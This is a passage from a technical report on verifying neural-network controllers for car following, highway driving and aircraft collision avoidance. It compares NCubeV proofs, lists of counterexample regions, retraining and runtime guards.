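|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 90 | 40 | 55 |
| 10 steps per second | 91.5 | 41 | 55.5 |
| 100 steps per second | 90.15 | 40.1 | 55.05 |

Suppose the cars start 55.2 m apart. Braking prevents a collision in reality and in a simulation with 100 steps per second, but with 10 steps per second, the simulated cars collide. The coarser simulation overestimates how far each car travels. This error is larger for the faster car, so the two errors don't cancel out.

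An error of half a metre matters only for states very close to the edge of the invariant. Representative inputs may well lie near that edge more often than random states do, because a solver that has to find only one solution can return a point on the boundary of the permitted set. This would help explain why the problem appeared in simulations started from the regions.

An engineer can identify an Euler crash by repeating the run with a finer step. In an example from Prebet and colleagues' slides, the braking car collides at 10 steps per second but stops in time at 100. They report that the finer step removed the spurious collisions, while the crashes caused by the network remained in almost all cases. Coarse simulation therefore doesn't account for the thousands of crashes in the table.

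A coarse step can also hide a real crash. If a car accelerates at 5 m/s² for one second, the same method with 10 steps per second moves it 25 cm too little. A car accelerating towards another may then miss it by a few centimetres in the simulation when it would have touched it in reality. It therefore makes sense to repeat near misses as well as crashes with a finer step.

### How to read the counts

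Dividing the number of crashes by the number of regions gives a crash rate only if every region received exactly one run. Prebet and colleagues write that they sampled trajectories from the representative inputs, but neither their paper nor their slides give the number of runs per region. All four crash counts are lower than the corresponding number of regions, which is consistent with one run per region but also with many other schemes. Anyone who needs a rate would have to determine the number of runs from the study's code, which LS-Lab (2025) published with a Docker image for running it.

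The number of regions doesn't measure how much of the input space is unsafe, so many small regions may matter less than one large one. In the two-unit network, each region counts once, although the violations in one cover almost 500 times the area of those in the other.

The count also depends on the network's structure. A larger network cuts the same area into more pieces, so one mistake, such as braking too late at high speed, can appear as thousands of neighbouring regions. Path enumeration may separate two pieces that share the same formula, because it cuts wherever a unit switches, even when the switch doesn't change the output. Since NCubeV examines the input space tile by tile, a piece that extends across several tiles can also appear more than once.

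The drop from 14,917 to 11,059 regions doesn't show that the second highway network is safer. It has 32 hidden units instead of 512, which tends to lower the count, but its query covers up to five cars, with ten positions and speeds instead of four, which allows many more regions. The rise from 538 to 4,852 crashes in default traffic doesn't show that the second network is more dangerous either, because the two sets of simulations start from different states and the assumptions about the ego car's brakes also differ.

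The number of regions also does not give the probability of failure, which depends on how often each situation occurs, something the verification does not take into account. The first highway network has 14,917 regions whatever the traffic, but it crashed in none of 1,000 ordinary runs in default traffic and in 996 of 1,000 behind a braking car. To estimate the probability, an engineer would need a realistic distribution of starting states and driver behaviour, and would have to simulate from that distribution instead of from the regions.

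If the count is zero, there are no violations and the safety theorem applies. Otherwise, the theorem doesn't guarantee safety, but the list of counterexample regions shows where to search for crashes.

### Searching for many different crashes instead

An engineer who mainly wants examples of failures doesn't need a complete list. *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, describes a search that collects unsafe trajectories of a drone steered by a neural network. The drone flies through a computer-generated scene, and the network receives the image from the drone's camera.

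Habeeb and colleagues also divide the input space into regions, but the camera's pixels determine the boundaries. If the drone moves slightly, every object may still fall on the same pixels, so the image doesn't change. They call a set of positions with identical images an image-invariant region. The network must give the same command everywhere in such a region, so drones that start at different points in it move in parallel until the next image. A program can therefore follow a whole block of positions at once.

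Two procedures use the counterexample regions. One tries to verify that every trajectory from a given starting area reaches a target without hitting anything. The other searches for unsafe trajectories, using priorities to choose where to look next, and aims to find many that are far apart in space. Engineers can then use these unsafe trajectories to retrain or redesign the network.

The search works with entire flights, so everything it finds is already a collision in the simulated scene, and no extra step is needed to get from a violation to a crash. The emphasis on spatial variety is also useful, because ten thousand neighbouring regions may all train a network to correct the same mistake, and a list of regions has no built-in way to pick out different ones. But a finished search doesn't show whether the trajectories it hasn't tried are free of collisions. Ruling out further collisions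 requires the verification procedure, which covers one scene and flights that end at the target.

NCubeV's list, by contrast, rules out violations in all states outside the listed regions, for any behaviour of the other car that the model allows. Teuber and colleagues draw a similar contrast with earlier work on the aircraft networks. That work used hand-made approximations and found individual failing points, but not all of them.

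Both methods find crashes in a simulator. Habeeb and colleagues cite an experiment in which Fremont and colleagues repeated simulated behaviour on a real test track. They reproduced 62.5 per cent of the unsafe cases, and 93.3 per cent of the safe ones remained safe.

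## What a proof costs and what a full list of violations costs

An engineer who runs NCubeV may want to find a single violation, list all of them, or prove that the network has none. Each takes a different amount of work.

To prove a controller safe, the verifier has to cover the entire input space, but it can often check many inputs at once. If rough bounds on the output show that the network brakes hard enough everywhere in a tile, the verifier does not need to split the tile into the pieces on which the network is affine. A search for a single violation can stop as soon as it finds one, so its length depends on where it starts. Listing every violation allows neither shortcut in the parts of the input space that contain violations. There, the verifier has to split each tile into single pieces, and the SMT solver has to test every piece that might contain a violation.

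The time to prove safety and the time to list all violations cannot both be measured on the same network. A safe network has no violations, so confirming that the full list is empty is the same as proving safety. If the network is unsafe, no proof exists, and finding one violation is enough to show this. Comparing proof times with listing times therefore requires at least two networks, and other differences between those networks may explain the result.

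### Eight aircraft networks

Teuber and colleagues timed NCubeV on the aircraft networks, each with 270 ReLU units. These networks come from earlier work by Julian and colleagues, part of the research on ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Each network outputs one of nine advisories, which range from a strong climb to a strong descent and include "clear of conflict". The advisories are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, which the benchmark defines as aircraft coming within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically.

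The envelope and the invariant come from an existing dL proof by Jeannin and colleagues. The queries cover another aircraft in level flight, height differences up to 8,000 ft, vertical speeds up to 100 ft/s and times from 40 to 6 seconds before a possible collision. They leave out the "clear of conflict" advisory, so a "safe" result means that none of the other advisories leads to a collision in these situations, provided that the aircraft start within the invariant. When Teuber and colleagues also let the other aircraft climb or descend, a partial search found violations even in the two networks that had passed.

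| Previous advisory | Result | Total time (h) | Time to first violation (h) | Counterexample regions | Linear queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | – | – | 1,700 |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | – | – | 1,800 |
| Descend at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 | 0.04 | 49,428 | 12,500 |
| Climb at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 | 0.08 | 34,658 | 13,100 |
| Strengthen descent to at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 0.97 | 5,360 | 18,600 |
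| Strengthen climb to at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 0.36 | 11,323 | 21,800 |
| Strengthen descent to at least 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 1.39 | 5,259 | 19,000 |
| Strengthen climb to at least 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 0.53 | 7,846 | 18,600 |

The two proofs took between a tenth and a twentieth of the time of the full lists of violations. But the six unsafe networks also had much larger queries, which Mosaic split into 7 to 13 times as many linear queries. The proofs averaged 0.56 and 0.74 seconds per linear query. Four of the six lists averaged hardly more, at 0.69 to 0.86 seconds. The other two, which have the most regions, averaged about 1.4 and 1.6 seconds.

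NCubeV derives the query from the envelope, so the query's size doesn't depend on whether the network is safe. Proving a network safe for the advisory "strengthen descent to at least 2,500 ft/min" would have required the same 19,000 linear queries. At 0.65 seconds each, the average for the two proofs, this would have taken about 3.4 hours, compared with 3.66 hours for the full list of violations. For "descend at least 1,500 ft/min", the same estimate gives about 2.3 hours, compared with 5.45 for the list. These estimates assume that all linear queries are equally hard, and they rest on only two proofs, but they suggest that a proof saves between very little and a bit more than half of the time.

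Finding a first violation took between 0.53 and 1.39 hours for three of the six unsafe networks, longer than either proof. For a fourth, it took about as long as the slower proof. The more regions a network had, the sooner its first violation was found, without exception among the six.

In the slowest case, NCubeV found 5,259 regions in 3.66 hours, an average of one every 2.5 seconds, but the first took 83 minutes. It works tile by tile, so the violations probably lay close together in tiles it reached late. Preparing the queries can explain only part of the delay, because NCubeV found the first violation for the network with the most queries after about 22 minutes.

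### Car following and the approximation setting

The two car-following networks with four layers of 64 units make a closer comparison, because they have the same structure and nearly the same query. The original is unsafe, so its time is for a full list. The retrained version passed the check, apart from a tiny area at very small gaps that the check left out. The times in seconds are:

| Approximation | Full list (original network) | Proof (retrained network) |
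|---|---|---|
| None | 228 | 277 |
| N = 1 | 87 | 124 |
| N = 2 | 300 | 70 |
| N = 3 | 139 | 102 |

Listing the violations took less time than the proof with no approximation and with the coarsest one, but more time with the two finer ones. At N = 2 the proof was more than four times as fast, mainly because N = 2 suited the original network badly. With the best setting for each network, the list took 87 seconds and the proof took 70.

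Teuber and colleagues explain that they lacked the computing resources to repeat these runs, and that a tool either solves such a problem or doesn't. This is a good reason to accept the verdicts from single runs, but not the running times.

### Is verifying quicker than enumerating?

Prebet and colleagues needed 3.6 hours to list all the violations for the first highway network and 1.9 hours for the second. Each list contains more than ten thousand regions. Because both networks were unsafe, neither time measures how long a proof of safety takes. Prebet and colleagues also don't report when the first violation appeared.

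They remark, citing Teuber and colleagues, that verifying safety with NCubeV is often quicker than enumerating all counterexamples. There is good reason to expect this, since each listed region needs extra splitting and an exact test, but the measurements support it only weakly. Query size accounts for most of the large difference between the aircraft networks, the car-following results are evenly divided, and none of the highway runs produced a proof. An engineer who has listed one network's violations should therefore allow about as much time to prove its successor safe, rather than count on needing only a tenth of it.

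A proof can also be slow if the network is safe by only a small margin, because the linear approximation then produces false counterexamples that the SMT solver has to rule out with exact tests. The aircraft network for "do not climb", which passed only after such tests, took about a third longer per linear query than the one for "do not descend".

A single run of NCubeV could provide a fairer comparison if the tool recorded the time for each tile. An engineer could then compare the times for tiles with and without violations in the same network. Neither study reports these times.

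### What makes the cost grow

Mosaic's worst-case bound on running time doubles with every additional unit and every additional inequality in the query, and grows far more with each additional input. The measured times grow much more slowly with the number of units. Teuber and colleagues also checked a car-following network with two layers of 64 units. They tested only two sizes, and going from 128 to 256 units raised the time from 47 to 87 seconds at N = 1 and from 53 to 300 seconds at N = 2.

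The growth is slower than the bound because these networks have few inputs. A layer of n units with I inputs divides the input space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, I)

pieces, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of n. With two inputs, this grows roughly as the square of n, and not as 2 to the power n. More inputs make a large difference. A layer of 16 units has at most 2,517 pieces with four inputs, but up to 58,651 with ten.

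The two highway networks differ in the number of both units and inputs. Prebet and colleagues expected the running time to grow exponentially with the size of the network, so they made the second one much smaller. The running time fell by only about half, but the query had also grown to cover more cars.

The number of inequalities matters most in the comparison between cars and aircraft. The networks are almost the same size, with 256 units in the larger car-following network and 270 in the aircraft networks. The car-following query produces 20 linear queries at N = 1 and took 87 seconds, while the queries for the unsafe aircraft networks produce at least 12,500 and took hours. An engineer who needs a faster check may therefore gain more from simplifying the safety condition than from shrinking the network.

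Teuber and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the 270 units in their work were close to the limit for checks that cover a network's whole input space. They cite other work of this kind with 100 units, and earlier methods for verifying safety over unlimited time that handled no more than 30. Some verifiers handle hundreds of thousands of units, but they check only small changes to a given input, which cover a tiny part of the input space.

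### Why counting is harder than finding

Finding one violation and accounting for all of them are also different problems in complexity theory. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network violates a linear condition is NP-complete. Checking a proposed violation is fast, but a method that always found one quickly would also quickly solve a large class of problems with no known fast method.

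Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting the violations is #P-complete. The class #P consists of problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has. Counting violations is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because a count above zero shows that one does. The proof uses an existing construction that turns a logical formula into a network. Each way of making the formula true corresponds to exactly one violation, so counting the violations also counts the formula's solutions, and counting those is a standard #P-complete problem.

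Since inputs are continuous, Marzari and colleagues count points on a fine grid and report a violation rate, the share of permitted inputs that violate the condition. For the two-unit example network, violations make up about 3.3 per cent of the invariant for gaps up to 100 m.

The exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether any input in a box violates the condition and whether any input satisfies it. The whole box is safe if no input violates the condition, and unsafe if no input satisfies it. Otherwise, the method cuts the box in half and repeats both checks on each half. In a small example, it finds 8,951 violations among 10,201 grid points, a rate of 87.7 per cent.

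Splitting the inputs into boxes takes a lot of computation along the border between safe and unsafe inputs. A slanted or curved border never matches the sides of a box, so the method must keep cutting until it reaches the resolution of the grid. NCubeV avoids much of this work because its polytopes follow the network's own dividing lines, but a list of whole polytopes doesn't give the violation rate.

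A later paper, *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), extends the result to listing. A complete list of the safe or unsafe inputs also gives their number, so listing them is at least as hard as counting them. Unless P equals NP, no fast deterministic method can guarantee even a count within a constant factor of the true one. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites the hardness of counting as the reason for recent work on approximate methods.

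These results concern the worst case, in which the number of inputs can grow without limit. A full list is still feasible for a controller with two inputs, as the 87-second run shows. The results are more relevant to a network whose inputs are the positions and speeds of many cars.

### Cheaper substitutes

The smallest compromise is to put a time limit on the exact tests and accept some false alarms. Teuber and colleagues did this in the Zeppelin study, where listing the violations took 4.1 hours.

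Another approach works backwards from the output. The preimage of an action is the set of all inputs for which the network chooses it. For the highway network, an engineer could compute the preimage of "accelerate" and look for overlap with the states where accelerating is forbidden. Exact preimages are expensive, so some methods approximate them, and the direction of the approximation determines what the result is worth:

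- An approximation that is too small contains only inputs for which the network really accelerates. Any overlap is a real violation, but a lack of overlap proves nothing.
- An approximation that is too large contains all such inputs and some others. A lack of overlap is a proof, but an overlap may be a false alarm.

Preimages suit networks that choose among a few actions. They suit the cruise control network less well, because its output is an acceleration and the accelerations the monitor accepts vary by state. Teuber and colleagues also object that working backwards alone loses the advantage of restricting the inputs to the invariant from the start.

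If the engineer needs only the violation rate, sampling can replace most of the exact count. CountingProVe, the approximate method in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, samples some violations and cuts the input space so that about half of them lie on each side. It keeps one side at random and repeats the process until the remaining part is small enough for an exact count. After ten cuts, that part should contain about 1/1,024 of all violations, so the method multiplies the count by 1,024. It then applies a safety factor, repeats the whole procedure and keeps the lowest estimate. The result is, with high probability, a lower bound on the violation rate, but it doesn't show where the violations are.

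The later paper's method, ε-ProVe, still reports the locations, but no longer with certainty. It draws random inputs from a box and runs the network on each. If all of them are safe, it marks the box as safe, and if all are unsafe, it marks the box as unsafe. If the results are mixed, it divides the box and repeats the test on each part, down to a minimum size ε.

Suppose more than 0.1 per cent of a box is unsafe. A random input then misses the unsafe part with probability below 0.999, and n independent inputs all miss it with probability below 0.999 to the power n. For 6,905 inputs, this is less than one in a thousand. In general, n safe samples show with confidence 1 − Rⁿ that at least a fraction R of the box is safe.

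This confidence applies to one box. With 10,000 boxes, a few could fail by chance, but about 16,100 samples per box would keep the risk of any failure below one in a thousand. Evaluating a small network on that many samples takes very little time. Sampling also easily handles squared terms, because it only evaluates the condition at each point, although Marzari and colleagues describe the method for conditions on a single output value.

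Sampling cannot provide a safety guarantee that holds however long the trip is, because the induction behind such a guarantee requires the network to comply in every state of the invariant. A box that is 99.9 per cent safe may still contain a state in which the car accelerates towards an obstacle, and a car may pass through that state on every trip.

### When to stop at the first violation

One confirmed violation is enough to withhold the safety guarantee from a network. If the engineer only needs to know whether the guarantee holds, the verifier should stop there. For the unsafe aircraft networks, completing the list of violations took another 2.3 to 5.4 hours.

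Random testing is also worth doing before starting the verifier. An engineer can draw random states from the invariant, run the network on each and evaluate the monitor. About 3 per cent of the inputs to the larger car-following network lead to unsafe actions, so 100 random states have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one violation, and checking them takes a fraction of a second. This test is stricter than checking for crashes in simulation, because it also catches forbidden actions that do not lead to a crash.

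If the verifier finds a violation within minutes, the full list will probably be long, judging by the six unsafe aircraft networks. The cause may then be a general fault in the training, such as a lack of emergency stops. It makes sense to correct that fault and retrain the network before listing its violations, since retraining would make an earlier list out of date.

A full list is worth the time if the engineer intends to retrain on the failing states, allow the network to drive only outside the listed regions, or search for crashes. A partial list serves the first two purposes poorly because it covers only the tiles that NCubeV has already searched. Retraining on it may leave faults in the other tiles, and those tiles remain unsafe to use. Searching the tiles in random order would make a partial list more representative, though neither study tried this.

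If verification stops early without finding a violation, safety remains unproven, because a car may drive from a checked tile into an unchecked one.

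## Repairing or guarding a network that fails

An engineer can repair a network that fails the check by using the list of counterexample regions to train it further until it passes. The engineer can instead guard the network by adding a runtime check, based on the controller monitor, that stops unsafe actions.

### What a full list adds to one counterexample

A single counterexample gives the next training run one state to start from. The network may learn to brake in that state and still fail half a metre away, and the engineer won't know until the verifier has run again. With the full list of counterexamples, training runs can start everywhere the network fails.

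Most of a region may be free of violations, so many states drawn from it at random may not be failures. The engineer can evaluate the monitor on each state in almost no time and keep only the failures.

The list also shows what the failures have in common. Where only its second unit is active, the two-unit example network fails at these gaps:

| Closing speed (m/s) | Shortest gap inside the invariant (m) | Network fails up to a gap of (m) |
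|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 56.1 |

The failures form a strip along the edge of the invariant. At every speed in the table, the network brakes too gently when a collision is barely avoidable. The counterexample at 5 m and 25 m/s is consistent with this diagnosis, but on its own it would be equally consistent with a network that misjudges only short gaps.

Finally, the list shows where something other than the network has to take over. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* sketches a development process in which engineers can also split a failing region into smaller ones and try to certify some of them. This is useful for the region where neither unit is active. All its violations lie at gaps of 62.5 cm or less, so splitting it there leaves about 94 per cent of the region free of violations. A rule that brakes fully at shorter gaps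 handles the rest, because the monitor accepts full braking in every state.

### The car-following repair

Teuber and colleagues used this method to repair their car-following network that has four layers of 64 units. They started about 13 per cent of the new training runs in counterexample regions and the rest as before. After two rounds, NCubeV certified the network for all permitted gaps above 0.08 m. For gaps up to that distance, an emergency-braking fallback can take over.

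Each round needs a new check because training changes the network's weights and regions. Correcting one fault can also create another elsewhere. For example, a network trained only on near-collisions might learn to brake all the time, so it makes sense to keep most runs ordinary.

The uncertified states make up only about 0.002 per cent of the invariant for gaps up to 100 m. With B = 100, a car at a gap of 8 cm is inside the invariant only if its closing speed is at most 4 m/s. The fallback is still necessary because the envelope permits a car to come this close. Without the fallback, a car could drive from a certified state into an uncertified one, where the induction behind the safety theorem would fail. With it, the network and the emergency brake together satisfy the monitor in every state of the permitted range.

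This is one successful repair of a two-input network that controls a car following another car whose speed never changes. It shows that retraining from counterexample regions can work, but gives little evidence of how many rounds a harder problem would take.

### The highway attempt

Prebet and colleagues also trained a second network after the first one failed, but they didn't start training runs in the listed regions. They used what the crashes had taught them to change the training conditions more generally:

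- 80 per cent of the starting states lay inside the invariant, so that a careful driver could avoid a crash.
- In each control round, a car had a 15 per cent chance of beginning an emergency brake, which it then continued.
- The network shrank from two layers of 256 units to two layers of 16, to make verification easier.
- Training lasted up to 40,000 steps instead of 20,000, and they kept the best network, which appeared after 22,000.
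- They assumed that the ego car could always brake at 5 m/s², the same as its maximum.

Emergency stops are common because each car has a 15 per cent chance of beginning one in each round. The chance that a car has begun one is 56 per cent after five rounds and 80 per cent after ten.

In 1,000 simulated runs behind a braking car, the new network never crashed, and its average reward (the score that training tries to maximise) was 16.08. The first network had earned 5.44 behind a braking car and crashed almost every time. Some of this improvement does not come from the training, because the first network was tested with only the ego car's guaranteed minimum braking, apparently 3 m/s². At that rate the car needs 150 m to stop from 30 m/s, compared with 90 m at 5 m/s².

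Verification then found more than ten thousand counterexample regions in the new network, possibly because of how the starting states for training were chosen. Prebet and colleagues let the simulator generate traffic at reduced density and kept only the states inside the invariant. More training runs wouldn't add starting states that the simulator never generates. The verifier also considered traffic with up to five cars, and the network may have rarely met some of those arrangements.

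The result therefore counts against making the training traffic harsher and then trusting a crash-free simulation, but not against retraining from counterexample regions, which nobody tried on the highway.

### Why training misses the worst case

Reinforcement learning, the method behind these networks, lets a network act, scores the outcome and adjusts the weights to raise the average score. Rare events have little effect on an average. Suppose following closely earns one extra point per trip and a crash loses 20. If one trip in 1,000 contains an emergency stop that a close follower can't handle, these crashes lower the average score by only 0.02 points per trip, so training will favour following closely. A larger penalty can change this preference only if emergency stops occur during training, because otherwise the penalty is never applied.

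The first highway network had this problem because its training included hardly any emergency stops and so did little to encourage keeping a long gap.

Even when a crash occurs in training, it may come long after the mistake. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 30 m/s coasts for a second, 80 m behind a car at 20 m/s that brakes fully. The collision comes more than five seconds after the decision to coast, and the network may have braked correctly at every decision in between. The penalty therefore follows good decisions as well as the bad one, and the training algorithm needs data from many such trips to separate them.

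Improvement can also hide remaining faults. A network that has learned to keep its distance seldom approaches the edge of the invariant, so it collects little experience there. Its score rises and crashes disappear from the tests, but the violations near the edge remain.

### Giving the network better feedback

A monitor can let the training algorithm penalise an unsafe action immediately, without waiting for a crash. Mitsch proposes converting the monitor into a numerical safety margin for each decision and adding that margin to the reward. A negative margin means that the action will lead to an unsafe state unless a safe fallback replaces it.

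A simple version uses the difference between the two sides of the monitor's main inequality. In the car-following model, at a gap of 5 m and a closing speed of 25 m/s, the margins are:

| Braking (m/s²) | Safety margin (m²/s²) | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −125 | rejects |
| 20 | −9 | rejects |
| 30 | 46 | accepts |
| 100 | 375 | accepts |

Braking at 20 m/s² still fails, but its margin is much better than that of not braking, so the margin indicates which way the network should change. A crash penalty doesn't indicate this, since both actions can end in a collision. But the margin keeps growing as the car brakes harder, so a network that maximises it would brake fully all the time. Mitsch notes that rescaling the margin can considerably affect learning. His paper describes the framework but doesn't test it.

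Another approach supplies the correct action directly. Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training*, trained small networks to steer model cars and quadrotor aircraft along a planned path. Their teacher is a model-predictive controller, which calculates a sequence of actions several steps ahead, carries out the first one and then plans again. It is reliable but takes a lot of computation, so the network learns to imitate it. Training proceeds in a loop:

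1. The teacher provides correct actions for an initial set of states, and the network trains on them.
2. A search program called a falsifier looks for a starting state from which the network leaves the safe corridor around the path or fails to make progress.
3. The teacher calculates what the vehicle should have done, and these examples join the training set.
4. The network trains again, and the loop continues until the falsifier finds nothing within a fixed number of trials, or until the number of rounds reaches a limit.

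The falsifier combines random sampling with gradient descent. It simulates a trip and finds the point where the vehicle comes closest to leaving the safe set. It then calculates how a small change in the starting state would move that point outwards, changes the start accordingly and tries again. Using this method, Clavière and colleagues found violations that large numbers of random samples had missed.

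Their loop succeeded in 44 of 50 cases, with networks of fewer than three layers and fewer than ten units per layer. A case counted as a success when the falsifier stopped finding counterexamples, which doesn't prove that none exist. Replacing the falsifier with NCubeV would provide that proof for car following, since an empty list of counterexamples from NCubeV rules out every violation. Each round would also be slower, and hours of verification per round would limit how many rounds an engineer could run.

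The dL model could also replace the teacher. Full braking is permitted in every state on NCubeV's list, so each failing state has at least one safe action. Always copying that action would make the ride unpleasant, but the monitor can help find a gentler one, such as the 22 m/s² that is just enough at 5 m and 25 m/s. Neither of the dL studies trained a network this way.

### Two ways to guard a network

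A guard checks each action as the network chooses it. Prebet and colleagues tried two guards on the first highway network. Both used the monitor that ModelPlex had derived from the envelope, but they responded differently when it rejected an action.

VeriPhy, which Bohrer and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces a rejected action with one from a fallback controller. For a car following another, the fallback is to brake. VeriPhy also generates the guard's code automatically, with a proof that the code, including its machine arithmetic, conforms to the model.

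Many trained networks rank all available actions by probability. Justified Speculative Control (JSC), which Fulton and Platzer published in the same year, removes the actions that the monitor rejects and carries out the most probable one that remains.

In the earlier highway example, the ego car drives at 30 m/s, the car ahead drives at 20 m/s and the position difference is 100 m. Suppose the network gives "accelerate" a probability of 60 per cent, "idle" 30 per cent and "brake" 10 per cent. Accelerating requires more than 120 m, so both guards reject it. VeriPhy then brakes, while JSC lets the car idle, because idling has the next-highest probability and requires only 85 m. At a position difference of 80 m, idling would be unsafe too, and both guards would brake.

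Prebet and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of guard and traffic, all starting inside the invariant. The conference slides by Prebet and colleagues give the complete results:

| | Network alone | With VeriPhy | With JSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, default traffic | 17.63 ± 0.21 | 16.72 ± 0.32 | 17.63 ± 0.21 |
| Crashes, default traffic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward, car ahead braking | 5.44 ± 1.27 | 16.47 ± 0.05 | 16.47 ± 0.05 |
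| Crashes, car ahead braking | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

When the car ahead braked, both guards prevented all crashes and tripled the reward. In default traffic, where the unguarded network didn't crash either, VeriPhy lowered the reward by about 5 per cent and JSC didn't measurably lower it.

The difference comes from how the guards replace actions. JSC chose "idle" in 6.3 per cent of time steps, and VeriPhy never did. Since VeriPhy lets through every action the monitor accepts, the network apparently never had "idle" as its first choice where idling was safe. JSC must therefore have idled when the network chose "accelerate", in situations where VeriPhy would have braked. Behind a braking car the two guards received the same reward, presumably because braking was usually the only safe choice.

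### What these guards left out

Neither guard ran in its complete form. The VeriPhy guard was a Python program without the proof that its code was correct, so a programming or rounding error could let an unsafe action through.

JSC normally includes a second monitor, which compares the observed motion with the dL model. The safety proof covers only behaviour that the model allows, so the restrictions apply only while the motion agrees with the model. In early experiments, the simulator deviated from the model so often that this monitor would have switched the guard off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore tested only whether the current state lies inside the invariant. They also had to widen the permitted speeds, because the simulator occasionally produced a speed below zero or above the limit, which would have disabled the guard.

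These changes make sense in an experiment, but they remove a warning. If the car ahead brakes harder than the model allows, a full model monitor can detect the mismatch, whereas an invariant test detects it only once the gap is too short, when even full braking may be too late.

The proof supports the guards more strongly than the crash-free simulations do. A correctly implemented guard allows only actions that the envelope allows, so in the model, a trip that starts inside the invariant never leads to a collision.

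### Choosing between repair and a guard

A guard can be enough if safety is the only goal. The safety theorem requires every action to satisfy the monitor, whether the network chose it or the guard substituted it. The engineer doesn't need to know the network's weights or verify the network. The network can be any size, and the same guard still works after retraining. At each decision the guard only evaluates a short formula, while verifying the first highway network took hours and ended without a proof.

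The guard also doesn't need the highway query's assumption that each car further ahead is faster than the one behind it, because it checks the network's output directly, regardless of how the network produced it. The guarantee still depends on the car directly ahead braking no harder than the model permits, a condition that fails if that car hits another one.

Retraining showed no performance advantage over adding a guard here either. Behind a braking car, the unrepaired network with a guard earned 16.47, and the retrained network without one earned 16.08 despite having the stronger brakes. The two sets of runs started from different states, so the small difference means little.

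Repairing a network is still worthwhile, because the guard rarely has to intervene if the repaired network rarely chooses a forbidden action. Mitsch considers frequent intervention by monitors and fallback controllers undesirable. Emergency braking, for example, is uncomfortable for passengers and unexpected for the driver behind, and the guard's model includes only a single car ahead, not that driver. Frequent intervention can also defeat the purpose of the vehicle, as with the cautious Asmeta enforcer that let a car cover only 80 m in 100 seconds.

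Engineers can also use a guard such as JSC during training to keep the network from carrying out forbidden actions. Mitsch objects that this confines learning to actions that engineers have already verified. If the envelope is too strict, as the highway condition is near top speed, the network can't learn that some forbidden actions are harmless.

A guard must also measure the positions and speeds used in the monitor at every decision, and its software must keep running for as long as the car drives. Whenever it rejects an action, it needs a safe one to replace it. A car behind another can always brake, but other systems may have no obvious fallback, and Prebet and colleagues name these as a case for verifying the network itself. They also mention controllers that choose from a continuous range. JSC can test three highway actions one after another, but the cruise control network outputs a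 single acceleration and doesn't rank alternatives. A guard for it would have to brake fully or calculate a permitted acceleration close to the one it rejected.

Repair and guarding also work well together. Two rounds of retraining left the car-following network with violations only at gaps up to 8 cm, where a rule to brake fully is enough without a monitor. Had the training stopped earlier, the same rule could have covered the remaining counterexample regions, but the car would have braked fully even in their harmless parts. The monitor is the better guard in that case, because it intervenes only when the network's action is forbidden.

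## Other ways to verify a driving network, and when to choose them

NCubeV can only check a network that has few inputs and for which somebody has already proved an envelope and an invariant. A network that makes a car follow another along a lane meets these requirements. But there may be no known invariant suitable for a car that steers around corners, and a network that reads camera images has far too many inputs. Other methods need less preparation or allow larger inputs, but they prove different and often weaker properties.

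### Following a set of states through time

Closed-loop tools compute the set of states that the car can reach after each decision, and the two-unit example network shows how errors enter these sets. Suppose the gap is 20 m and the closing speed c is between 9.9 and 10.1 m/s. Only the second unit is active, so the network brakes at 0.4c − 2, which is between 1.96 and 2.04 m/s². A faster car brakes harder, so after 0.1 s the closing speed is between 9.704 and 9.896 m/s. A tool that stores only the lowest and highest value of each quantity doesn't record how braking depends on speed. It combines the highest speed with the gentlest braking and the lowest speed with the hardest braking, which gives a wider range of 9.696 to 9.904 m/s.

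The true range shrinks by 4 per cent with each decision, while the computed range grows by 4 per cent. After 20 decisions the computed range is about 0.44 m/s wide, five times the true width. This happens even though the network is a single affine function on the whole set and the motion is easy to calculate.

More precise tools keep track of the relationship between speed and braking. *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, by Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, explains one way to do this, using star sets, for small cruise control networks. A star set consists of a centre, some direction vectors, and linear constraints on how far the set extends along them. A weighted sum changes the centre and the directions but not the constraints, so the result is exact.

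ReLU units are harder to handle if they are active in only part of the set. The second unit of the example computes max(0, c − 5). If c lies between 4 and 6 m/s, the tool can split the set at 5 m/s, as nnenum does, but the number of sets may double at every such unit and again at later decisions. Or it can keep one set and enclose the unit's output in a triangle, which at 5 m/s allows any output from 0 to 0.5, although the true output is 0. The tool must then allow for up to 0.2 m/s² of braking that the network never applies and carry this error into the next step. For a car that steers, the equations of motion contain sines and cosines, which the tool usually has to enclose as well.

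The example also shows why the result holds only for a fixed time. A tool that checks the first two seconds of this trip can correctly report that the car is safe during that time. At the end of those two seconds, the cars are about 3 m apart and closing at 7 m/s, and they collide less than half a second later.

### The comparison on car following

Teuber and colleagues compared NCubeV with four closed-loop tools on car following, using their network architecture with four layers of 64 units. The tools came from the 2022 ARCH competition, a yearly comparison of tools for systems that combine software with continuous motion.

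| Tool | Configurations tried | Share of the states | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 4 | 0.009% | 711 s | safe for 0.1 s |
| JuliaReach | 4 | 0.009% | – | unknown |
| CORA | 10 | 0.009% | – | unknown |
| POLAR | 12 | 0.009% | – | unknown |
| NCubeV | 1 | 100% | 124 s | safe for unlimited time |

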